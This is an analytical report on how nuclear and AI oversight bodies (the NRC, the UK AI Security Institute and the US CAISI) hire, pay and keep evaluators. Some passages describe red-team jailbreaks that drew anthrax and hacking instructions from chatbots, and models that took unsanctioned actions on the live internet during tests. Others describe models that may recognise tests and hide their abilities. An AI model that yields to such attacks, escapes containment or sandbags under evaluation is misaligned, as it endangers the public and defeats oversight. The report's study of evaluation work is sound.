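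The agency still shrank by 16% in two years, to 2,477 employees in June 2026, according to GAO figures cited by Freedom Bunker. About 740 people left and 270 joined. Attrition rose from 7.6% in fiscal year 2024 to 12.4% in 2025, while a federal hiring freeze held back replacements. The NRC dismissed only four people, and by the spring of 2026 it was hiring faster than it was losing staff.

The NRC told a Senate committee in 2025 that it expected no involuntary layoffs and would rely on attrition and internal moves. Attrition is kinder than layoffs, but it gives managers little control over which skills they lose. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows", according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

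For fiscal year 2027 the NRC requested money for 2,606 full-time posts, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026). That is about 7% fewer than in 2026 but roughly 130 more than the number of people it employed in June, so the budget is not the immediate limit. Filling those posts will take time. The agency's inspector general found that hiring took 148 days on average and involved eight steps, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

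The NRC's leaders are trying to reduce the work instead of hiring for all of it. Chairman Ho Nieh told the House in April 2026 that the agency had hired a lot of people the last time it expected a wave of work, and that this time it was changing how it makes decisions. Officials told GAO that efficiency measures could reduce the number of posts needed by about 300. One plan is to reuse test data from the Departments of Energy and Defense.

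Another proposal would cut annual inspection hours at existing plants by 40%, according to an internal document described in *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026). The inspectors stationed at each plant would stay. Whether the cut is efficient depends on what inspectors found during the hours the NRC would drop. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed.

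Freedom Bunker argues that keeping the lost staff might not have mattered, because the NRC recently approved construction of a small reactor in 14 months, four months early. That is impressive, but the comparison with Vogtle is weak because Vogtle's licence covered operation as well as construction, and the NRC reviewed it alongside many other applications. Crowell warned senators that the agency was meeting its new deadlines while handling applications roughly one at a time, and might struggle when several arrived for different technologies.

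Most of the officials and outsiders GAO interviewed were not worried about safety or the timeliness of reviews, but GAO thought it was too soon to assess whether the changes had made up for the lost staff.

### How many posts to open

A simple calculation shows why a growing body has to hire before it needs the people. Suppose it has Q qualified employees, just enough for today's work. Each year, its workload grows by a fraction g and a fraction a of its qualified staff leave. Filling a post with a qualified person takes L years from the time it opens, including recruitment and training.

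A post opened today will produce a qualified employee L years from now. By then the body will need Q × (1 + g)^L of them. Over the following year, it will have to add a fraction g of that number to keep up with the work, and replace the fraction a who leave. The number of posts to open each year is therefore about:

(g + a) × Q × (1 + g)^L

All the inputs in this table are illustrative. The body starts with 50 qualified employees and loses 12% a year.

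| Yearly growth in workload | Years from opening a post to a qualified employee | Posts to open this year | Share of the staff it needs if it plans for today's workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 9 | 93% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 24 | 88% |
| 30% | 1.5 | 31 | 67% |
| 30% | 3 | 46 | 46% |

The last column describes a body that always opens enough posts to cover its current workload, including replacements for people who leave. At 30% annual growth, the workload is 1.48 times as large by the time the recruits qualify 18 months later. The body then has 1/(1 + g)^L, or about 67%, of the people it needs, and it stays at that level for as long as the growth continues, even if it fills every post on schedule. At 5% growth the shortfall is only 7%, which staff might be able to cover with overtime.

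The NRC's plan in the mid-2000s provides a rough check on the formula. Growing from 3,100 to nearly 4,000 employees by 2010 meant adding about 6% a year, and attrition was also about 6%. Ignoring the delay, the formula gives 372 hires a year, which is within the NRC's range of 300 to 400. A two-year delay would raise the figure to only 418. The delay matters much more to a small body growing 30% a year than it did to the NRC.

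The formula leaves out departures during training and gains in productivity, which can change the answer a lot. If one in ten recruits leaves during training, the body in the main example has to open about 35 posts instead of 31. It needs only about 19 new posts if each employee can handle 10% more work every year.

Staff knowledge also goes out of date. If qualified staff have to spend a fifth of their time learning new methods, the body needs about 63 people to do the work of 50, and 39 new posts a year. The formula doesn't account for the time experienced employees spend teaching recruits either, and it gives only the hiring needed to keep up with the work. A body that is already short of staff has to hire more to catch up.

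If the NRC continued to lose 12.4% of its staff a year, it would have to hire about 307 people a year just to stay at its June 2026 size. It hired fewer than that in the previous two years combined. If recruitment takes 148 days and training takes at least a year, someone hired for a post that opens in January 2027 is unlikely to be working as an independent reviewer before the middle of 2028.

### When the forecast is wrong

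The same formula gives a misleading result if g is wrong. Suppose the illustrative body expects 30% growth and expands from 50 qualified people to 85 in two years, but its workload grows by only 5% a year. It needs 55 people, so it has 30 too many. If it stops hiring and attrition stays at 12%, the surplus will last about two and a half years. With attrition of 6%, it will last nearly four years. The surplus would last longer if recruits were still in training when hiring stopped.

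Because a new employee takes 18 months to qualify, the body has to start hiring again about a year after it stopped, while it still has too many people. Managers will find that hard to defend in a budget meeting, but waiting until the surplus is gone would cause the next shortage.

Fast-growing bodies are also more exposed to a bad forecast, because more of their hiring depends on forecast growth. About half of the NRC's recruits in fiscal year 2006 replaced people who had left, so the agency would have needed them even without new reactors. In the example with 30% growth, replacements make up only 29% of hiring.

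The NRC's difficulty arose partly because it based its forecast on companies' stated plans. A letter of intent to apply costs very little compared with a reactor, which could cost more than $4 billion. GAO recommended criteria for prioritizing applications if the NRC had too much work. One factor under consideration was evidence that the applicant had committed money to building soon. The NRC could have used the same evidence to pace its hiring, for example by opening some posts when companies announced their plans and the rest when they ordered major parts.

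### Making surplus staff useful

Hiring too many people is less wasteful if they can do other necessary work. In 2006 the NRC studied the tasks in reviewing a new reactor and found that most of the skills were "portable" from its work on existing plants. Only a few were specific to new reactors, such as some kinds of hydrology and reactor physics. The NRC filled much of its new office by transferring people from the office that oversaw existing reactors, and many of them could presumably go back. It could therefore hire general engineers early at fairly low risk, and be more cautious about hiring specialists in a single design.

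Contractors can also limit the risk, because an agency can stop ordering work if applications don't arrive. The NRC planned to use more than 200 work orders for this purpose. But its own staff had to define the work and judge the results, and much of what the contractors learned would leave with them. Contractors may also be unavailable when several agencies or companies need the same specialists.

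Research is probably the best use of quiet periods for staff whose skills would otherwise decline. The NRC's research office, which had 225 people in 2006, produces experimental data and computer simulations for safety decisions. A reviewer who spends a slow year improving these tools should be better prepared for the next application. An AI evaluation body could similarly use the time between major models to build new tests. However, this work justifies keeping the extra staff only if it is useful to later reviews.

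How many surplus staff an overseer should accept depends partly on what happens when it has too few. Nobody may build a reactor without the NRC's permission, so the NRC can make an applicant wait. The delay is expensive, but the reactor cannot run in the meantime. If an AI evaluation body has no power to delay a model, the developer may release it before the tests are finished. It may be better for such a body to have a few more evaluators than it needs than to have too few, even if it forecasts demand no better than the NRC did.

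## The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute tests the most capable AI models for the British government. It had more than 30 technical staff in May 2024 and more than 100 two years later, although it pays far less than AI companies offer their most sought-after researchers. Unlike the NRC, it cannot make a company wait for permission to release a model, so it has to find the model's dangers before a release date the company chooses.

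### Building the team from 2023

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He recalled that the pace of progress surprised even them, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A government taskforce began work that June, and in November Sunak announced the institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

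The taskforce recruited well-known people first. Progress reports on the AI Security Institute's website show that within 11 weeks the taskforce had an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI research, and had hired professors from Oxford and Cambridge. By the end of October 2023 it had recruited leaders from OpenAI and tripled the capacity of its research team. Another 23 researchers had started by 5 February 2024. During those months the institute also began testing models before their release. By 20 May it had more than 30 researchers and was opening an office in San Francisco, partly to hire people there.

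By June 2026 the AI Security Institute reported having more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. If both totals are roughly right, the technical team grew by roughly 80% a year, compared with about 6% a year at the NRC in the mid-2000s. The count is uncertain because The New York Times put the whole workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026. Technical staff also include engineers who run the computing platform, so the number who can design and judge a test is smaller.

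The senior recruits probably made later hiring easier. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Young researchers give up less by joining the government if they can work with people like them. Irving and Summerfield can also judge applicants' ability, which an ordinary civil service panel might struggle to do.

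The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister. He abolished the department, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, as set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*.

### What the institute pays

Most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, made up of a base salary and a technical allowance. The figures below come from the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, which has a July 2026 deadline. The last column applies the advertised pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary.

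| Level | Salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,600 |

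These jobs are outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital and data specialists because they require deep expertise in advanced AI. The allowance makes up between 39% and 50% of the salary, but the employer pays no pension contribution on it, so at level 7 the employer's contribution is worth only about 15% of the salary.

A month earlier, another job advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, listed the same total salaries but lower base pay. Between the two advertisements, base pay rose by 4% to 7% and the allowance fell by the same amount in pounds, so employees gained only a larger pension contribution, worth roughly £800 to £1,000 a year at levels 3 to 6.

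Few recruits start near the top of the pay scale. In its June advertisement, the institute sought researchers for the difficult, specialised work of studying whether models hide their abilities or reasoning. It expected to appoint them at level 4, or possibly level 5 for exceptional candidates, so most would earn £85,000 to £95,000.

According to The New York Times, many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. The institute's pay ceiling was worth about $195,000 in May 2026, so even a $2 million package would be about ten times as much. Probably only a small group of researchers get offers that large, and the gap is likely to be much smaller for an ordinary software engineer.

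Company shares can widen the gap further. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that its value could soon reach $900 billion. Someone in Hogarth's position may lose more by giving up shares than by taking a lower salary.

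The institute receives £66 million a year and could afford to pay some people more. Paying 100 people the top salary and pension contribution would cost about £17 million a year before payroll taxes, or a quarter of that budget. Doubling the salaries of 20 people at the top level would cost another £2.9 million. The pay ceiling therefore probably has less to do with a shortage of money than with what ministers think a public employee should earn.

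### Clearance, promotion and turnover

Some recruits describe their time at the institute as a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't expect to stay. The institute's progress reports count people who joined but not people who left, and the June and July advertisements give no contract length. In August the institute was still advertising for a manager in its cyber team (*Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*), but the advertisement does not show whether the post is new or somebody has left it.

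As with the OPCW's seven-year limit, short stays would reduce the number of qualified staff. If recruits take six months to qualify, a team of 100 would have about 17 people in training at any time with an average stay of three years, and 25 with an average stay of two.

Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, described some reasons why people might leave or never join. He said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that rigid promotion structures cause frustration, and that long security checks can stop experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. The security engineer job advertised in July, for example, needs a clearance that normally requires five years' residence.

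Wallich thought that even well-meant hiring rules could hide unusual talent. Name-blind recruitment reduces bias, but in a small research field it may stop a panel from recognising an applicant's published work. The institute has piloted "Class Approvals", which speed up hiring but keep the interviews and oversight. It also tests skills directly, and applicants for the June research posts could face a technical assessment and a research interview before meeting senior leaders.

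Turnover among the institute's leaders is easier to see. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May 2026, but Henry de Zoete was director by September. At the end of that month Jade Leung, who had helped build the technical team, stepped down as chief technology officer for personal reasons. She became part-time adviser and vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute can still draw on some of her knowledge, but an adviser cannot run the technical team day to day.

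Hogarth warned in July that random reorganisations also drive civil servants to leave, as Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported. Evaluators with well-paid alternatives may leave sooner than most. It is too early to tell whether the move to the Cabinet Office has driven staff away.

### Computers, software and outside researchers

The institute attracts people partly by offering things that few other employers can. It has priority access to British public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, although it shares them with other researchers. Developers let it test models before release, and several give it "reasoning traces", the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. For someone who wants to compare rival companies' models, this access may make up for part of the pay gap.

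Staff also get five days a year for learning, a learning allowance, and money for conferences. They can publish research and work with outside scientists. Much of the institute's casework is developing new methods, whereas the US select-agent inspectors of 2017 had to stop their casework to learn them.

In spring 2024 the institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use and change. Evaluators can use Inspect to give a model a series of prompts, let the model use software tools, hold long conversations with it, and have another model grade its answers. The institute added dozens of ready-made tests that November. Outsiders can find faults in the software and write new tests, and some applicants already know how to use it. The June advertisement lists Inspect among the tools in which experience is an advantage. Releasing the software may therefore shorten qualification time,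 though developers could train their models to do well on any test that becomes public.

The institute uses grants to reach outside specialists whom it could not or need not employ. Its Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. In February 2026 the project had £27 million from the institute and its partners and announced its first 60 projects. An agreement with Australia in May also made staff exchanges possible, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

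This way the institute can draw on far more expertise than it has on its payroll, as the IAEA does by relying on national laboratories. But the institute still needs its own people when a new model arrives and the results are due within days, because a university team with a two-year project is of little help then.

### What the evaluators found in 2026

One group of evaluators, called a "red team", attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The New York Times watched four of its members ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused. The team then used its own algorithm to send thousands of prompts until the chatbot gave a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The team also took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. It reports such weaknesses to the developer, which tries to fix them.

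The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. This shows that its staff are skilled attackers, but a pass-or-fail result is nearly useless to a minister if every model fails. The time and skill needed to break a model's safeguards are more informative, because a safeguard that takes weeks to break will stop many attackers who would get past one that takes six hours.

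In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The institute was the only non-American government body to receive access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, so the government had an independent assessment almost as soon as the public knew about Mythos. Security experts cited the findings widely. The work may have taken longer than six days, since a minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had received the model before its release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

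Evaluators also built a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. They found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly. A long exercise like this tests whether a model can carry out steps that depend on earlier ones, which separate questions cannot test. Success in the exercise doesn't guarantee success against a real company, which may have defenders who notice the attack and respond.

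A third set of tests compared closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

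If a closed model has a dangerous cyber skill at release, governments and network owners may have only four to seven months to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same skill. The developer of an open model cannot withdraw copies that people already have, and users can remove its safeguards.

### The incident in the institute's own tests

In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI models had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet during its own tests. In October, AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that models from the developers OpenAI and Anthropic had also been involved in security incidents during testing.

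An evaluator who asks a chatbot about anthrax mostly needs to know biology and how to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Testing an agent is more like working in a high-containment laboratory, and it requires skills that even an excellent AI researcher may never have practised. The evaluator has to keep the agent away from outside systems, watch what it does, and know how to stop it. If the agent reaches an outside system, someone has to reconstruct its actions from the records and warn the owners of every system it accessed.

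The institute had begun recruiting for some of these skills before the disclosure. Its July advertisement sought an engineer to help isolate test environments, protect passwords and keys, and plan how to detect and respond to problems during evaluations. The institute's *Expression of Interest* also invited technical specialists in controlling agents and investigating their actions to come forward. Hiring fully remedies only a shortage of security engineers. Incidents can also happen because competent engineers make a mistake or because a model does something nobody foresaw.

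Stricter containment also makes tests less informative. Evaluators cannot see what an agent would do on the real internet if it has no connection, and a crude imitation may reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Some of the institute's researchers study this problem, because a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide what it can do. Evaluators therefore need an imitation realistic enough that the model does not recognise the test and secure enough to contain the model. They would benefit from having security engineers help design a test from the start, instead of approving it at the end.

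### AI agents as extra evaluators

The institute expects its researchers to use AI. Applicants for the June posts had to be able to "build, supervise and orchestrate AI agents" while checking the quality of the results. Agents can write test software, run an experiment many times and sort through long records of a model's behaviour. The red team's automated prompts already let four people try thousands of approaches, too many to type by hand.

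Evaluators who try more prompts may not complete more evaluations, and good measurements of the effect on their output are hard to find. The gain may be smaller than it first appears. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents can take over half of an evaluator's work and do it four times as fast. The whole job then takes 62.5% of the original time, so the evaluator can do 60% more. If checking the agents' work adds back 10% of the original time, the gain falls to about 38%.

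Even a gain of that size would greatly help a team that struggles to hire. But an agent's mistakes are hardest to notice in the hardest parts of the job, which are deciding which abilities would be dangerous and whether a test would reveal them. An agent built on a model similar to the one under test might overlook the same things. Developers can use agents too, so evaluators may get more done without catching up with developers.

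The institute could measure the benefit of agents by giving the same evaluation to two similar teams, only one of which uses them. It would first need to plant known weaknesses in the model, to check that the faster team had not missed more of them.

### Whether capacity is keeping pace

The speed of the Mythos report suggests that the institute can keep up with an important release when it has early access. The institute says it tested more systems in 2025 than in any earlier year, but that does not show how many models it had to skip or how thoroughly it examined the rest.

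People who know the institute well worry about whether oversight can keep pace with AI. Leung said she lost sleep over how fast the technology was moving compared with institutions such as governments. Wallich said that evaluation cycles tend to lag behind deployment, because some risks appear only once people are using a system. He also said that safety staff and investment in public institutions were growing more slowly than private AI research.

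In a letter to Burnham published on 30 November 2026, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they said they remained highly uncertain about this. The Straits Times article *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quoted their view that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence those techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute benefits when the government takes AI risk seriously, so its warnings deserve some scrutiny, but few others have tested as many unreleased models. The directors were also describing a limit of the science, which more evaluators could study but might not solve.

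In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) of the House of Commons complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date when members were away. These are small signs of strain, and may reflect the change of ministry or poor organisation as much as a shortage of staff.

In October the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, AFP reported. The effect on staffing depends on how quickly the money arrives. Spread over four years, it would add £30 million a year, or 45% of the £66 million budget. The institute could then open many more posts, but the salary ceiling and security checks would still make some hard to fill.

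### Influence without legal powers

The institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In May 2024, when the institute was six months old, a House of Commons committee praised its growing team but expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models, according to Research Professional News. Access has improved since then, and the institute says companies now give it privileged insight into how they develop their models. However, The New York Times reports that its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. Without it, they may find a dangerous behaviour but be unable to work out the cause.

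Access may also depend on the US government. In the House of Lords debate in June 2026, a peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make Mythos and Fable, another of its models, unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. If a foreign government can impose such a restriction, even a developer that wants to give the institute access may be unable to. The institute's budget is about eight times that of its US counterpart, but more funding would not lift such a restriction.

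When the institute finds a serious danger, it can tell the developer, ministers and the intelligence agencies, or publish its results, but it cannot stop a model's release. In July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark answered a question about whether the institute would receive statutory powers by saying that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That approach suits an AI system used in a hospital, which already has regulators, but is less suited to a model that could help an attacker anywhere before any particular regulator is responsible for its use.

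The lack of powers has some advantages. Developers may show more to a body that will help them fix a weakness than to one that could fine them. Evaluators can also spend their time on research instead of preparing legal cases. A law could preserve much of this by requiring developers to provide access while leaving decisions about release to someone else. But Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Even a limited legal role could change how openly companies deal with it.

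For now, the institute's influence depends heavily on the prime minister. It has survived two changes of prime minister since Sunak founded it, and Burnham has used its warnings to argue for an international agreement on AI. Being close to him helps it get money, attention and probably recruits. However, on his first day in office Burnham abolished the department that housed it, and a successor less interested in AI risk could cut its budget or move it again. Rebuilding the team afterwards would take much longer, because many of its members could find better-paid work at the companies they had been testing.

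## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced AI models for the US government, much as the AI Security Institute does in Britain. It can skip some of the usual federal hiring steps, but Congress has given it only $10 million a year, and it lost two directors between April and July 2026. The White House has also restricted what CAISI publishes and reportedly plans to supervise it more closely.

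### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

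The testing work has continued through both changes of name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for skills that could help with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. Its small staff also has to look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems, help industry write standards, and oppose foreign rules that the centre considers a burden on American technology.

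In March 2026, NIST told its advisory committee that CAISI had agreements with three leading developers (NIST, 2026). The agreements gave CAISI's evaluators access to models before release and let them try to break the models' safeguards, which a developer's terms of service would normally forbid. CAISI had also built an imitation of Google's office software, filled with thousands of realistic files, to test whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent working in it. Another CAISI program automatically searches for attacks that work and measures how much effort it takes to exploit each model.

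CAISI gets much of its specialist knowledge from other organisations, as the IAEA and the UK institute do. It chairs a taskforce of experts from other federal agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. It also has research agreements with universities and outside testing organisations.

### What $10 million a year can buy

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre also had $5 million that year from a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for computing projects. This brought its total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

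Comparisons of CAISI's funding with its UK counterpart's differ in whether they count the loan. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the UK institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's. Transformer, which counts the loan, puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's.

Transformer also reported in July 2026 that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If the UK institute had about 100 people, CAISI had about 30. The UK total may have been higher, which would raise the estimate for CAISI. Staff counts for earlier years are hard to find, so it is unclear whether CAISI has grown since 2023.

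If each employee costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, thirty people would cost $7.5 million, leaving $2.5 million of a $10 million budget for computing, contracts and travel. Hiring ten more people would use up the remainder. The $250,000 is an assumption, and developers or other agencies may provide some computing for free, but the centre could not match the UK institute's staff on its present budget.

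CAISI has attracted some excellent people despite its small budget. Transformer writes that many consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's language model alignment team, as its head of AI safety. CAISI's team of 30 depends heavily on people like him, but he has presumably left, since he now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he founded, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

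It is harder to say how many dangers CAISI misses because of its smaller budget. Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on its GPT-5.6 model and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. But CAISI's agreements allow it to share results with developers in confidence, so it may have found weaknesses that the companies fixed without crediting it.

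### H.R. 9363 and the case for $100 million

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), on 18 June 2026. The bill would establish the centre in law for the first time and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

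Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million when the House science committee considered the bill on 25 June, then withdrew it. He acknowledged that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. Transformer adds that a House rule prevented the bill from exceeding the appropriations committee's $20 million ceiling. The $20 million therefore reflects House procedure more than an estimate of the centre's workload, while $100 million was Obernolte's rough judgement.

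| Budget | Amount per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Regular funding, fiscal years 2024–2026 | $10 million | Approved by Congress |
| Regular funding plus the technology loan | about $15 million | Lasts two years |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Approved by the House science committee |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | Not introduced by July 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million (nearly $90 million) | Before the increase promised in October 2026 |

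The $20 million would double CAISI's regular funding, but it is only a third more than the centre had in 2026 with the loan. Obernolte's broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would provide $100 million a year for three years. It stalled because most Democrats thought it would override too many state AI laws.

The committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to none. In August, Modern Action still listed that vote as the bill's latest step. TechCentral.ie's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort* notes that Congress began its final session of the term in November and that Democrats take control in January 2027. If the bill has not become law by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The change of control may not hurt its chances, because Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment.

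### Direct hiring and tours of duty

Federal agencies normally have to rate and rank job applicants and give preference to military veterans. Direct-hire authority lets them skip these steps where candidates are scarce. In 2026, NIST used this authority to advertise for technical staff at CAISI because of a "severe shortage of candidates". Managers could choose any applicant who met the minimum requirements, although some displaced federal employees still got priority. The NRC gained similar authority in 2024 but had not used it two years later.

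Other parts of the advertisement look less suited to recruiting AI researchers. NIST classed the post as an information technology job, so applicants had to demonstrate "customer service" as well as experience in AI or software. A degree could not replace that experience, though research done while studying might count towards it. Recruits might also have to serve a one-year trial period, after which they would lose the job unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them was in the public interest. Someone with a secure job at an AI company may hesitate to accept those terms.

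Ordinary federal salaries stop at a little under $200,000 a year, which is far below what AI companies offer leading researchers but close to the top salary at the UK institute. The salary ceiling is therefore unlikely to explain why the UK institute is so much larger. H.R. 9363 would let CAISI hire up to 15 technical experts at the higher rates paid to senior executives, according to PolicyRisk. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew that amendment too.

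By a rough estimate, faster hiring would add far fewer people to CAISI than an extra $10 million a year could. Suppose that six of CAISI's 30 employees leave each year, and that each post stays empty for 148 days, the recent average time to hire at the NRC. About 2.4 posts would then be empty at any time. If direct hiring cut the delay to 60 days, about one post would be empty, so the team would have about 1.4 more people on average. The extra $10 million could pay for 40 more people at $250,000 each, if CAISI spent all of it on staff.

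This probably understates the value of direct hiring, because good candidates may take other jobs while a slow agency decides. But the authority can only help CAISI fill posts it can afford, so it would matter much more if the centre suddenly had money for dozens of new ones. In March NIST was still asking its advisers how to speed up recruitment of AI researchers, which suggests that direct hiring had not solved the problem.

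Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants experts to join CAISI for "tours of duty", meaning a few years in government between other jobs. He told a House hearing in July 2026 that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that recruiting them "does require resources". The appointment in NIST's advertisement fits this idea because managers could extend it to four years without a new competition.

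As at the UK institute, short stays would mean that part of the team is always in training. The centre therefore needs people who stay long enough to train newcomers and decide what they should work on, but in 2026 even its directors did not stay long.

### Two directors gone in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House forced him out after four days. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

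Burns's removal also makes tours of duty harder to arrange. Most people who know how to test the strongest models have worked for one of a few companies, and they may now wonder whether they could lose a government job because of a dispute between their old employer and the White House.

Chris Fall, who had worked at the Department of Energy during Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. Financial Express reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became the center's acting director. He was still doing both jobs in November.

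An employee who started in early April would have had three directors by the end of July. Such turnover could drive people away or discourage them from applying. The Associated Press reports that the centre has "experienced departures", but does not say how many people left or why. They may have left for higher pay, or because of the limits on what they could publish.

The UK institute also changed directors in 2026 and lost its chief technology officer, but it kept testing and publishing, so a change of director does not have to disrupt an evaluation body's work. CAISI's changes were more abrupt and it had fewer people to keep the work going, so the same amount of turnover may have done more damage there. Monthly figures for applications, vacancies and departures would help to test this. The harm from unstable leadership is plausible but so far unproven, while the limit set by the budget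 can mostly be calculated.

More staff would not necessarily have given CAISI more influence. In June the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested the technology days earlier, but that its results seem to have had little effect on the decision. The president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders had more influence. No law requires them or the AI companies to act on CAISI's findings.

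### Limits on publishing

CAISI used to publish some of its evaluations, including one in spring 2026 of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. CAISI continued testing internally, according to Hindustan Times.

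The halt may not have been complete. In November NIST's website listed a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, which its developer had released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. CAISI may therefore still publish findings about Chinese models but not American ones. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

The centre has good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack could help attackers, and developers may share more if they trust the centre to be discreet. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, because outside researchers cannot check the evaluators' methods. It may also hurt recruitment, since researchers build their careers on published work and the UK institute lets its staff publish.

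### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

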